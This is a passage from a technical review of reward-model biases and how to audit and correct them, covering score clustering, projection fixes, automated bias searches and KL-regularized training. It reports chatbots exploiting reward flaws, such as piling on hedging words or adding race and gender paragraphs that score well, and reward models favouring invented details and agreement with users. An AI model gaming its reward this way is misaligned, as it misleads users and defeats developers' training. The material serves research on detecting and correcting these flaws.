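| ArmoRM | 93.3 → 85.4 | 35.4 → 56.0 | 68.6 | 36.3 |

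The raw scores separate right answers from wrong ones very well, but more than half of the pairs of equally good answers don't tie. Some of those score differences may be justified, because the test counts all wrong answers as equally bad. If someone asks for a color of the rainbow, "brown" is arguably a better answer than "Tuesday".

Clustering raised specificity for all four models. Viswanathan and colleagues describe the loss of discrimination as modest, which is fair for the two Skywork models but not really for GRM, which lost 14 points. The losses are large for every model on the stricter measure in the last two columns, because a prompt fails if even one wrong answer is in the same group as a right one. The specificity gain for Skywork V1 is also uncertain. A second table, about the number of dropout runs, uses what seem to be the same settings but gives its clustered specificity as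 43.6 per cent, barely more than the raw 42.4.

The Wimbledon scores suggest how clustering can go wrong. Cabal, Farah, Sock and Hingis are within 6.5 points of each other, so with Δ at 10 they would probably form one group of two right and two wrong answers. Novak Djokovic, 18 points above Farah, would be left out. Clustering would therefore keep the largest unjustified gap and also remove the score differences between right and wrong answers within the group. The proof rules this out by assuming that irrelevant features never matter more than worth does.

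### A planted preference for hedging

Unwanted preferences in real reward models range from flattery to mentions of goblins, and their exact size is hard to know, so Viswanathan and colleagues planted one. In most of their training pairs, one response followed the instructions, the other didn't, and both had the same style. In the remaining 10 or 20 per cent, both responses were equally correct, and the preferred response was the one with hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe".

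They then trained a chatbot on the resulting rewards. With 20 per cent hedging pairs and raw scores, it got better at following instructions at first, then worse as it used more hedging words. Its answer to one riddle began "You could be a Casino possibly" and added "possibly" to almost every clause after that. With clustered scores, it settled on an answer that began "I am a Casino" and hedged only a little, and its ability to follow instructions did not decline.

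A simpler remedy, clipping the most extreme 20 per cent of the scores, worked well with 10 per cent hedging pairs but failed badly with 20 per cent. Clustering has an advantage because a small bonus for hedging often isn't enough to lift a response into the next group. But the experiment also favours clustering, because the planted preference was deliberately made weaker than the main one.

### Does clustering ever hurt?

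Viswanathan and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ordinary prompts with four real reward models. They used GRPO, a training algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt and rewards each one relative to the group's average. For each reward model, they compared training on raw scores with training on clustered scores, using three benchmarks and two strengths of a penalty for drifting from the original model. Across these 24 comparisons, they report 10 clear improvements from clustering and no significant losses.

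Some of the improvements from clustering scores are large enough to matter. With GRM and the weaker penalty, training on raw scores reduced accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 47.2 to 39.5 per cent, while training on clustered scores reduced it only to 45.9 per cent.

The paper's table contains an exception to the claim that clustering never hurts. With Skywork V2 and the stronger penalty, accuracy on the same benchmark was 51.6 per cent with raw scores and 33.4 per cent with clustered ones. The standard deviation over the three clustered runs was 28.3 points, which fits two runs near 50 per cent and one near 1 per cent. In the failed run, the chatbot answered the worked examples in the test prompt instead of the question. The loss doesn't count as significant because that one run made the spread so wide.

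Runs with raw scores failed in the same way more often than runs with clustered scores, so clustering may not be to blame. The evidence suggests that clustering usually helps or makes little difference, but it comes from three runs per setting with one base model and one training algorithm, which isn't enough to show that clustering never hurts. Clustering also makes training about 15 per cent slower.

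### Preferences that persist in strong models

Clustering doesn't reveal what a reward model's unjustified gaps depend on. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for preferences that researchers already suspected, which is easier than searching for unknown ones. Four of the models are recent, including one that led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time, and the fifth is an older model based on DeBERTa.

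The length test compared wrong solutions to school mathematics problems with right ones of about 170 words, and then with padded versions of the right ones, which averaged 477 words. Padding shouldn't make a right solution lose to a wrong one. DeBERTa had the familiar preference for long answers, so the padded solutions won more often than the unpadded ones. With several newer models, the padded solutions won less often. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and they seem to have overcorrected.

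All five models also penalized expressions of doubt. When a right answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent. When the answer was wrong, all the models scored the confident version higher, although a wrong answer that expresses doubt is surely less harmful.

Fein and colleagues tested for agreement with the user by adding a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that a reward model had answered correctly without one. The models then favored the user's wrong answer in 24 to 63 per cent of cases. A Skywork model had the lowest rate and DeBERTa the highest, while a recent model from the Allen Institute reached 58 per cent.

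They report two further preferences as new. The position of an answer in a list of options changed accuracy by 2 to 28 per cent. Scores also correlated with how typical a response was of a particular language model's style. These correlations averaged about 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. Part of the correlation could reflect quality, if some language models write better answers.

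### Removing a direction from the representation

For some of these preferences, Fein and colleagues found a simple correction that requires no retraining. They collect the final representations of responses with a feature, such as expressions of doubt, and of matching responses without it. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is a vector p. They then subtract from each representation h the part that lies along p:

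h′ = h − (p · h) p

If the scoring layer is linear with weights w, the new score is

w · h′ = (w − (w · p) p) · h

So the correction amounts to replacing w with a new reward direction w′ perpendicular to p. This deliberately makes the score insensitive to the feature, so two responses whose representations differ only along p now receive exactly the same score.

In the toy model with w = (2, −1, 0), where the second number measures rudeness, removing the rudeness direction gives w′ = (2, 0, 0). A polite and a rude response with the same accuracy now get the same score. The points (1, 0, 5) and (2, 2, −3), which used to tie at 2, now score 2 and 4. The set of points with exactly the same score has as many dimensions as before, but it has tilted, so some old ties break and new ones form. With a tolerance of ε, the set gets larger, because it extends ε/‖w′‖ to either side and w′ is shorter than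 w whenever the removed direction p had any effect on the score.

The correction worked well for length. For DeBERTa, the correlation between length and score on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.611 to 0.067, even though the direction came only from school mathematics. In best-of-64 sampling on mathematics problems, the average size of that correlation among responses to the same prompt fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent.

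Removing the doubt direction reduced the penalty on hedged answers in all five models. Afterwards, the models still favored confident answers to questions they could answer correctly but favored hedged answers to the rest, which is better than being completely indifferent to doubt.

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1 per cent before any correction and between 69.3 and 70.1 per cent after each one, so the measured losses were under one point. The formal test rules out only losses of more than 5 points, which is about the distance between the top five models in the ranking.

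A full correction can remove too much. Fein and colleagues attached "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to right and wrong answers and measured how well the best-scoring label correlated with the model's actual correctness. Removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.182 to 0.386 for one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.350 to 0.129 for another. They preserved it in the second model only by removing half of each component, evidently because confidence there carried useful information as well as bias.

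The correction did not work for agreement with the user. No setting reduced agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing some other harm. A single direction seems to produce both kinds of agreement, so the correction can't make a reward model indifferent to the bad kind without losing the good kind.

### Irrelevant details in the prompt

A prompt can also contain details that shouldn't matter, such as the race or gender of someone who wants cooking instructions. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in one such detail. A language model labeled each pair by whether the detail should affect the answer, and judged that it shouldn't in 1,737 of them.

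Using these pairs, they had a recent 8-billion-parameter Skywork model score identical responses under both versions of a prompt. The score was higher under the "white" version than under the "black" one in 69 per cent of comparisons, and higher under "male" than under "female" in 74 per cent. The average gap was about 0.24 points in both cases.

Most of this apparent discrimination has no effect on training. GRPO compares only responses to the same prompt, so a bonus that every response to the "white" prompt receives cancels out.

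A smaller effect, a bonus for matching a response to the person's race or gender, doesn't cancel out. Responses that a chatbot had written for the "white" prompt scored 0.331 points higher under that prompt than under the "black" one, while responses written for the "black" prompt scored only 0.153 points higher under the "white" one. Half the difference, about 0.09 points, is the bonus for race. The bonus for gender is about 0.15 points. Both are small, but they favor different answers for different people where the answer should be the same.

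One possible remedy is reward symmetrization, which averages a response's scores under the two prompts:

½ [r(x, y) + r(x′, τ(y))]

Here x and x′ are the two prompts, and τ swaps words such as "she" and "he" in the response. A response that does well only under its own prompt loses some of its reward. But the average doesn't penalize the gap between the two scores. In Demir and colleagues' example, a response that scores 10 and 2 averages 6, so it beats a response that scores 5 under both prompts.

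They therefore tried adding a penalty on the gap between groups of responses. The obvious choice is to compare the average score of responses to x with that of responses to x′, but the free constants make those averages incomparable. Their preferred version scores both groups under the same prompt:

E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))]

where y is a response to x and y′ a response to x′. Any constant that belongs to x now cancels. Training reduces the square of this gap, along with that of the matching gap under x′.

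Demir and colleagues started from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had first trained on prompts that didn't mention people. Ordinary GRPO made its answers more helpful but less consistent between the two versions of a prompt. The researchers used three language models to check the answers for differences in advice, tone and assumed ability, and for unrequested remarks about race or gender. The penalty with both groups under one prompt scored best on these checks and kept most of the gain in helpfulness. Symmetrization reduced stereotypes, but the chatbot trained with it sometimes added whole paragraphs about race or gender, perhaps because such paragraphs score well under both prompts.

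These methods all correct the training signal but leave the reward model unchanged. None of them kept the chatbot as consistent as it was before reinforcement learning.

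## How can unknown preferences be found?

A hand-made probe, such as the ones for doubt and for agreement with the user, tests only for preferences its author thought of. An automated search found that a leading reward model often gives text a higher score when it has three spaces between words, which hardly anyone would think to check.

### Letting a language model propose the attribute

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, ran this search on Skywork-V2-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. They looked for attributes, features of a text that can be described briefly, such as "ends with 'Hope this helps!'".

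To measure the effect of an attribute A, a language model rewrites a response so that it has A and otherwise changes as little as possible. The two versions form a counterfactual pair. The reward model's bias strength is the average score difference over many prompts and responses:

R(A) = E[r(x, y with A) − r(x, y without A)]

Both versions answer the same prompt, so the free constant cancels. A judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares the same pairs, and J(A) is the share of pairs in which it prefers the version with A. The attribute counts as a bias if the reward model favors it (R(A) > 0) and the judge disfavors it (J(A) < 0.5).

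The search runs separately for each topic, such as debugging Python code or ideas for TikTok videos:

1. Six open language models answer prompts on the topic, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. Another language model reads several answers to the same prompt, with their scores, and proposes attributes that are more common in the high-scoring ones. Merging similar proposals leaves 64.
3. Measure R(A) for each attribute on a small batch of prompts. Drop the lowest values, up to 40 per cent of the attributes, but never one with a positive value.
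4. Measure J(A) for the rest and drop the highest values in the same way, up to 30 per cent.
5. Keep the 16 attributes with the best combinations of high R(A) and low J(A).
6. Have a language model write four variations of each, and return to step 3.

After five rounds, the search has tested 64 + 4 × 64 = 320 attributes. In step 2, Wang and colleagues reverse the scores and ask what the low-scoring answers have in common, which steers the proposals towards undesirable attributes. They don't mention reward models in that prompt, because that might produce a list of well-known biases.

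The best attributes then went through a stricter test on new prompts, using rewriting models from three companies, and a check by hand. This left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics, including ending with "Hope this helps!", claiming to learn continuously from conversations, and pretending to have just run a web search. On a final set of unseen prompts, the reward model's preference and the judge's opposite preference were both statistically significant for 10 of the 17.

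### Triple spaces and invented quotations

The triple-space attribute came from the topic of political opinions. The search started from a single sampled response with a typo in it.

| Round | Attribute | Bias strength | Judge win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6 |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0 |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22 |
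| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3 |

The reward model rightly penalized typos and doubled words, so a search that tested only the first proposals would have found nothing here. These attributes stayed in the search because step 3 removes at most 40 per cent of candidates, even when more have negative values. In the last round the bias strength fell, but the judge's win rate also fell, which makes the case against the reward model clearer. Each row comes from a different small batch of prompts, so part of the fall from 0.91 to 0.41 could be noise.

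Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 0.41 means the reward model predicts a 60 per cent chance that raters will choose the version with triple spaces. Wang and colleagues found the same preference for most, but not all, topics that call for plain conversational text.

The other case they examined is more serious. For questions about plausible but made-up events, the search found that the reward model gave higher scores to answers with short, unsourced quotations from a named official or agency. In one pair, the original answer was only a disclaimer about being unable to provide information about newspaper articles, and the rewritten one added a denial from an invented editor-in-chief.

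The search had found only a narrow case of what Wang and colleagues suspected was a broader preference, and they had to guess the broader one themselves. They wrote an attribute by hand that asked for specific, subtly false details about the event. Adding such details raised the score by 2.52 points on average, while the judge preferred the version with them in only 15.6 per cent of pairs. With a gap of 2.52, the predicted chance that raters would choose the version with invented details is 93 per cent.

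### How much does the search miss?

To find out, Wang and colleagues planted biases based on three attributes that a simple program can detect: opening with a word such as "Sure", using section headers, and using lists. They used the same ordinary reward model as both the reward model and the judge, but added b points to the reward model's score for a response with the attribute and subtracted b points from the judge's. They also added random noise to both scores to represent everything else that might affect them.

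The language model in step 2 often proposed the planted attribute even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. This suggests that its proposals don't depend only on the scores. It probably also lists whatever stands out in the responses, such as "Sure" at the beginning.

How often the attribute occurred mattered more. Detection worked best when there were good shares of responses both with and without the attribute, because nobody can notice a feature that is in every response or in none. Each detection rate comes from only ten trials, so the exact figures are uncertain.

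The later rounds partly make up for this. For 5 of the 17 candidates, including triple spaces, the attribute appeared in 0.0 per cent of ordinary responses, so reading samples would probably not have revealed them. Wang and colleagues also compared three versions of the process, each with a total of 320 attributes. Five rounds with four variations each gave the best results, followed by three rounds with eight, and then a single round. They ran each version only once, so the ranking is suggestive at best.

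The planted biases tested only the search's first proposals. Wang and colleagues conclude that they probably haven't missed any obvious and pervasive bias, but that rarer ones very likely remain. Their results also depend on the topics they wrote down. When they checked known formatting biases, for instance, the reward model strongly favored lists in how-to guides but not in a broad mixture of prompts.

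*RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a similar method that starts from pairs of responses. It generated possible explanations for the score differences in 50 pairs scored by a reward model based on Mistral 7B, filtered them with counterfactual tests and merged those that remained into six. These included redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. Retraining on data built from these explanations made three reward models more resistant to such cues and largely preserved their general accuracy.

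### Searching for misscored responses

A search can also skip the descriptions and look for individual responses with the wrong score. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) does this with a method called REFORM. It starts from a prompt with a good and a bad response, and looks for new responses that are clearly good but score low, or clearly bad but score high.

To find a good response with too low a score, they take a policy trained to write good responses and let it write a new one, token by token. At each position, they consider only the tokens that the policy rates most likely, and pick the one that minimizes

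r(x, response so far + token) − α log π(token)

Here π(token) is the probability the policy assigns to the token, and α sets the weight given to fluency. (The published formula has a plus sign, which is probably a misprint because it would favor unlikely tokens.) The result counts as a failure if it scores below the original bad response.

The search for bad responses that score too high uses a policy trained on the same data with the labels swapped, this time to maximize the score plus the fluency term. A generated response counts as a failure if it scores above the original good response.

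REFORM relies on two approximations. First, the reward model scores unfinished responses, although it was trained on complete ones. Second, only the choice of policy keeps a response in its class while the search pushes its score toward the other class, so Pathmanathan and Huang had Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 check whether the responses still belonged to the right class.

On two safety datasets, REFORM found good responses with too low a score more often than either random edits or asking a language model to change a specified attribute of a response. It did about as well as those methods at finding bad responses with too high a score. This may be because generic edits easily find common ways to raise a score, while the ways to lower a good response's score are more specific to each reward model.

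The failures can then serve as training data. Pathmanathan and Huang took the 5 per cent of training pairs that the reward model ranked most confidently, searched for failures around them, and retrained the model with those failures added and correctly labelled. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs fell slightly, from 63.3 to 62.7 per cent on one dataset and from 68.8 to 67.0 per cent on the other. In the version published in 2026, they reported an average gain in robustness of 35 to 45 per cent, on tests that included padded answers and misspelled harmful words.

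REFORM finds failures but not the reasons for them, as the paper notes. Someone still has to work out what the misscored responses have in common. One could ask a language model to propose shared features, as in step 2 of the search by Wang and colleagues, and then test those features with counterfactual pairs.

### Editing until the choice flips

Another approach starts from a reward model's choice between two responses. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2025) edits one of the responses and checks whether the model still makes the same choice. It calls an edit that flips the choice a counterfactual, and one that doesn't a semifactual.

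In one illustration, someone asks how to pass a chemistry exam. The reward model scores advice to revise bonding types and practise with a friend higher than a vague suggestion to read a book. Changing "bonding types" to "some things" lowers the advice's score, but it still beats the vague suggestion. The vague suggestion wins only when "practise with a friend" is changed to "copy from a friend". In this case, the choice depends more on honesty than on detail.

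Jiang and colleagues use 15 fixed attributes, such as clarity, harmlessness and appropriateness. For each one, GPT-4o identifies the relevant words in a response and rewrites the text around them to make the preferred response worse or the rejected one better. Because the edits are designed to reverse the original choice, they flip it fairly often. The method found, for each of the two responses, an edit that flipped the choice in 69 per cent of comparisons about harmlessness, 80 per cent of those about helpfulness, and 33 per cent of those in a dataset with much longer responses. With undirected edits, the figure was at most 26 per cent.

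Counting the flips over many comparisons shows which attributes a reward model is most sensitive to. This method gave the expected result when three reward models were tested on comparisons from the harmlessness data. The only model that had learned from that data responded most to edits about harm.

Even with a fixed list of attributes, this method can produce surprises, because the language model determines how each edit is made. To make replies such as "What do you mean?" less appropriate, GPT-4o often inserted "the hell", which raised some scores. Jiang and colleagues then tested this insertion on 110 replies. A reward model based on Pythia scored the rude version higher in 75 per cent of cases, two DeBERTa models did so in 51 and 56 per cent, and two newer models with 8 billion parameters did so in 30 and 15 per cent.

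Only the first of these figures looks like a hidden preference for rudeness. The two DeBERTa models were close to chance, which fits a blind spot better, because their scores apparently don't respond consistently to the insult.

Counting flips alone doesn't show how an edit affected the score. If an edit meant to lower the preferred response's score raises it instead, the choice stays the same, so the edit counts as a semifactual, just like one that has no effect. An edit can also lower the score a lot and still be a semifactual. For example, if two responses score 5 and 1, lowering the first score to 1.5 doesn't change the choice. Anyone using this method to look for indifference should therefore record how far the score moved, not only whether the choice flipped.

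### Scoring every possible short answer

If answers are limited to a single token, every possible answer can be scored. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten open reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer. Models based on Gemma have a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, twice as many as those based on Llama 3.

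Even two models from the same developer gave very different results. The top answer was "LOVE" for a small Gemma-based model and "freedom" for a Llama-based one. The Gemma-based model's lowest-ranked answers included slurs and words for violence. The Llama-based model's were mostly fragments of computer code, but the word "homosexuals" ranked second to last in the whole vocabulary.

The published rankings also contain exact indifference sets for one-token answers. The Gemma-based model gave the same score, −9.312, to "killers", "massacres" and "prostitutes". It gave −9.250 to both "pathologist" and "blacks". The scores in this range are multiples of 0.0625, the spacing of the BF16 format between 8 and 16, so rounding probably explains why the ties are exact, but not why the model scores these words so similarly.

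To compare the models with people, Christian and colleagues used 1.8 million choices between pairs of Wikipedia topics, made by about 12,500 visitors to a website. "Black people" came roughly 200th in the human ranking of more than 7,000 topics, but 6,591st in the average ranking of the reward models. The visitors aren't a representative sample and also saw pictures, but that can hardly explain such a large gap.

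Christian and colleagues suspect that the cause is safety training. Words for minority groups often appear in hateful text, which raters reject, and a reward model may learn to penalize the words themselves. The results of a further search, for answers of two or three tokens, fit this explanation. In the small Gemma-based model, answers containing "Jews" were among the lowest-scoring both for the greatest thing ever and for the worst thing ever. A low score is right for the second question, but low scores for both suggest that the model penalizes any mention of the group.

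The reward models also ranked the Wikipedia topics differently. The average Kendall correlation between two models was 0.55, which means that they put about 78 per cent of pairs in the same order. The average between a model and the human ranking was 0.29, or about 65 per cent of pairs. The top-ranked topic was "Unconditional love" for five models, "Sports bra" for one, and the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* for ArmoRM. Auditing one reward model therefore provides little information about another, even if both do well on the same benchmark.

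Some of the disagreement among reward models seems to come from their base language models. Christian and colleagues found that models with the same base had more similar rankings, even after accounting for their benchmark positions. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) follows this up with more exhaustive token searches and controlled training runs, and reaches the conclusion in its title.

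Christian and colleagues also report that common words score higher than rare ones, but this evidence is weaker. For "the best thing ever", all ten models showed the effect at first, but only two did after the researchers adjusted for positive words being more common. For "the worst thing ever", the same adjustment raised the number from seven to eight.

This method is limited because chatbots rarely answer in one word. Even two-token answers number in the billions, so Christian and colleagues searched them by following the reward model's gradient, which requires access to its weights.

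### Turning a reward model into a rubric

Most of these methods find one preference at a time. OpenAI researchers have tried to summarize all of a reward model's preferences in a written rubric, a list of criteria for grading a response. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, give the rubric to a language-model judge and measure how well its choices match those of the reward model. They look for the rubric that minimizes

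E[KL(P(a beats b) from the reward model ‖ P(a beats b) from the judge with the rubric)]

To do this, they use reinforcement learning to train another language model to write rubrics. In each round the model writes several rubrics, the judge applies them to a set of response pairs, and rubrics that match the reward model better get a higher reward. A summary of what worked goes into the prompt for the next round.

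Sodhi and colleagues applied this to two reward models. One learned from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users, the other from experts who knew OpenAI's policies well. The rubric for the first model described concrete results, such as code or lists, as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies", and included a preference for answers that accept the user's premise and confirm it confidently. The rubric for the experts' model put more weight on accuracy, brief refusals and not claiming to have done things like sending an email. The two groups saw different prompts and responses, so not all of these differences come from differences between the people.

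In another test, the reward model judged the look of web pages. The rubric gave more weight to layout and typography than to whether a page worked, and in one comparison the model preferred a better-looking page with broken buttons. A developer would want to know about this preference before training a chatbot to build websites.

On held-out pairs, the rubrics for the ordinary users' model correctly predicted about 76 per cent of choices, where guessing would give 50. Rare quirks could easily account for some of the rest. If a reward model's preference for triple spaces decided one comparison in a thousand, adding it to the rubric would improve the match by at most a tenth of a percentage point, so the search would be unlikely to include it.

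A good match also doesn't prove that the reward model uses the criteria in the rubric. If confident answers also tend to be longer, a rubric that rewards confidence will match a reward model that rewards length. Counterfactual pairs that differ only in confidence or only in length could show which one affects the score.

### Looking inside with sparse autoencoders

Zhang and colleagues built a reward model on a sparse autoencoder, so an auditor can sort its features by weight, read the texts that activate the most influential ones, and look for anything surprising. For example, a feature that GPT-4o described as derogatory and offensive has one of the larger negative weights, −0.000828. One of the texts that activated it is a fairly mild joke about an American, a Brit and a German in a bar. It would be worth testing whether this reward model penalizes harmless jokes, as it might.

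Sparse autoencoders also work on ordinary reward models. Researchers trained them on the activations of a 7-billion-parameter reward model, estimated how much each feature affected the score, and checked the estimates by removing the most influential features one at a time. Some results were odd. Web addresses and "I don't know" lowered the score, and adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised it. Removing the relevant features usually eliminated only part of the effect.

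An autoencoder may not be necessary for finding unknown preferences. A developer could read some high-scoring responses, notice that many of them contain thanks, and add thanks to other responses to see whether their scores rise. Developers already find biases such as the preference for length this way. An autoencoder could still help, because an edit often changes more than its author intended. Someone who shortens an answer may also remove its final full stop, and a list of active features could reveal that the punctuation had its own effect on the score.

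So far, the evidence favors the simpler approach. The search by Wang and colleagues essentially automates reading samples and editing them, and it found preferences that nobody had suspected. They also looked for undesirable autoencoder features that raise the score, and found this less fruitful, although they think it deserves more study. A fair test would apply both approaches to the same reward model with the same budget.

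### What each method needs and misses

| Method | Access to the reward model | Other requirements | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolving attributes | Scores only | Rewriting models and a judge | Attributes that neither the samples nor the variations reach |
| REFORM | Scores, including those of unfinished responses | A policy for each class, and a judge to check the class | The reasons for the failures |
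| Contrastive edits | Scores only | A list of attributes and a rewriting model | Anything outside the list |
| One-token search | Scores only | A human ranking for comparison | Preferences that depend on longer text |
| Rubric search | Scores only | A judge that follows the rubric, and a model to write it | Quirks that decide few comparisons |
| Sparse autoencoders | Weights and activations | A language model to describe the features | Preferences that no single feature captures |

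An outside auditor who can only submit text and receive scores could use every method except the last. Methods that rely on a judge will miss any mistake the judge shares with the reward model.

Most of these searches look for score differences, so they are better at finding hidden preferences than blind spots. Wang and colleagues keep an attribute only if R(A) is positive. A search for blind spots would instead keep attributes that the judge clearly marks down (J(A) far below one half) but that seem not to affect the reward model's score (R(A) close to zero). Wang and colleagues didn't try this, but they note that their setup can compare any two models, so this search would mainly require a different selection rule.

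That rule would need more than the average. If an attribute raises half of the scores by 2 points and lowers the other half by 2, R(A) is zero even though no pair ties. A search for blind spots should therefore count the pairs whose scores are within the tolerance ε of each other.

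## What does training do with differences the reward ignores?

A reward model that gives a right answer and a wrong one the same score doesn't push a policy to switch from one to the other. Wrong answers can still become far more common during training. How common they become depends largely on what the policy did before training and on whether its developers penalize it for drifting from that behavior.

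### A penalty for drifting

Developers often subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy, its version before training. This is called KL regularization. For a single prompt, training then maximizes

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π(y) is the probability that the policy gives response y, and the sum runs over all responses. The KL term is Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), which is zero if the policy hasn't changed. As *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) explains, β determines how much extra reward it takes to justify a given distance from the reference policy.

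Writing out the penalty shows that each response effectively earns

r(y) + β log π_ref(y) − β log π(y)

The middle term favors responses that were likely before training, which keeps the text fluent. The last term favors responses the current policy rarely gives, which keeps its answers varied.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the best policy under this objective. J is strictly concave, so it has only one maximum. To find it, set the derivative with respect to each π(y) equal to a constant λ, because the probabilities have to add up to 1:

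r(y) + β log π_ref(y) − β log π(y) − β = λ

Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

### Ties keep their odds

Dividing this formula for one response, a, by the same formula for another, b, removes Z:

π*(a)/π*(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

If a and b have the same score, the last factor is 1, so their odds are the same as before training for any value of β.

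Suppose a policy answers a question correctly 10 per cent of the time. In 40 per cent of cases it gives a wrong but convincing answer, and in the other 50 per cent a clumsy one that nobody would rely on. The reward model gives the first two answers 1 point each and the clumsy one 0. With β = 0.5, the new probabilities are proportional to

right: 0.1 × e² = 0.74

wrong but convincing: 0.4 × e² = 2.96

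clumsy: 0.5 × e⁰ = 0.50

Dividing by the total gives about 18, 70 and 12 per cent. The ratio of right to wrong is still 1 to 4, but the policy now misleads people 70 per cent of the time, up from 40 per cent.

The average reward has risen from 0.5 to 0.88 and the share of right answers has nearly doubled, so a developer watching either number would think training had gone well. Lowering β doesn't help, because it only moves the shares towards 20, 80 and 0. For right answers to become as common as wrong ones, the reward model would have to score them β × log 4 higher, which is about 0.69 points here.

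The formula also shows that whether a near-tie behaves like a tie depends on β. A score gap of 0.1, which most people would call a tie, multiplies the odds by only 1.2 when β = 0.5, but by 12 when β = 0.04 and by more than 10^43 when β = 0.001. An auditor who wants to know what training will do should therefore choose a tolerance ε that is small compared with β.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use the same formula to explain why trained chatbots lose variety. With a small β, slight differences in reward leave one response with nearly all the probability. Among good responses with equal rewards, rare ones stay rare compared with common ones. The researchers propose raising the reward of each rare high-scoring response just enough to make it as likely as a common one. In experiments with language models and with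 models that design molecules, this made the results more varied without reducing quality.

In the example, this remedy would add 0.69 points to the right answer and produce shares of 46, 46 and 8 per cent. That is an improvement only because the right answer was the rarer one. If the policy had started with 40 per cent right answers and 10 per cent wrong ones, ordinary training would have ended with 18 per cent wrong answers, and the remedy would have raised that to 46 per cent.

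A real network may also be unable to reach the ideal policy that preserves these odds. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this with very simple policies that choose each token based only on the one before it. When the penalty was weak, nearly all of their output became valid, but they lost almost all variety and ended up further from the ideal distribution than other policies of the same kind. This happened with all eight starting models. Large language models are far more flexible, so this may matter less for them.

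### When a program gives the reward

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* that earlier methods for training on program-checked answers used a β of 0.04 or 0.001, but that most current ones set it to zero, which removes the penalty. The formula for the best policy then no longer applies, because all policies that always get the top score are equally good.

In *Reward Blindness*, Nair, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied this case in systems that turn questions into SQL database queries. A common reward gives a query 1 point if its output matches that of a reference query, and 0 otherwise. This reward isn't a learned model, but it still has blind spots. For the question "How many female students are enrolled?", one query reads only the table of students, while another also combines it with a table of courses that it doesn't need. Both return the same number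 and get 1 point, although the second is slower and more likely to break if someone reorganizes the database. A query can also get 1 point by using the wrong column, if that column happens to contain the right value.

The reward doesn't distinguish between failures either. A query that is correct except that it looks for "Female" where the database has "F" gets 0, the same as nonsense.

Nair and colleagues define a reward's sensitivity to an error e as

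| E[R given e] − E[R given no e] |

which is the difference in average reward between queries with the error and queries without it. Policy-gradient training, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, raises or lowers the probability of each response according to its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. If the sensitivity is zero, queries with the error and queries without it both have an average advantage of zero. This is the Reward Blindness theorem. Nair and colleagues conclude that training can then change how often the error occurs only through sampling noise, or through a correlation with something that does affect the reward.

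One simulation tracked two kinds of error in database queries during training. Errors in the filter conditions usually changed a query's output, while unnecessary joins (combinations of tables) never did. After 2,000 training steps, the filter error rate had fallen from 30 to 0.4 per cent, but the join error rate was still 20 per cent. In a variant where 30 per cent of join errors changed the output, the join error rate fell to 5.4 per cent after 500 steps. Adding a direct check for join errors to the reward reduced it to 2.1 per cent in the same number of steps, or 3.3 per cent if the check was often wrong.

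This was a simulation with two adjustable error rates, not a language model. Nair and colleagues also report that detectors flagged unnecessary joins in 5 to 12 per cent of queries from four real systems. Those systems were not produced by reinforcement learning, so the figures show that such errors are common but not that training leaves them in place.

### Correlation can move an ignored feature

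Suppose a policy writes "Let me check" in 60 per cent of its right answers and 40 per cent of its wrong ones, and that half its answers are right. If training raises the share of right answers to 90 per cent and changes nothing else, the phrase goes from 50 to 58 per cent of all answers. This happens even though the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, so two answers that differed only in the phrase would get the same score.

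The sensitivity that Nair and colleagues define would not be zero here, because answers with the phrase have a higher average reward. This sensitivity measures association, while comparing a counterfactual pair shows whether the feature itself affects the score. An auditor needs both measurements to predict what training will do to a feature.

### Common responses gain on rare ones

Noise and correlation aren't the only ways in which an ignored difference can change. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze a policy that has a separate adjustable number for each response. They assume tiny training steps with no sampling noise and no penalty. The odds between responses i and j then change at the rate

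d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

where p is a response's probability and a is its advantage. If both have the same positive advantage, the more common one gains on the other, because the policy gives it more often and so reinforces it more often.

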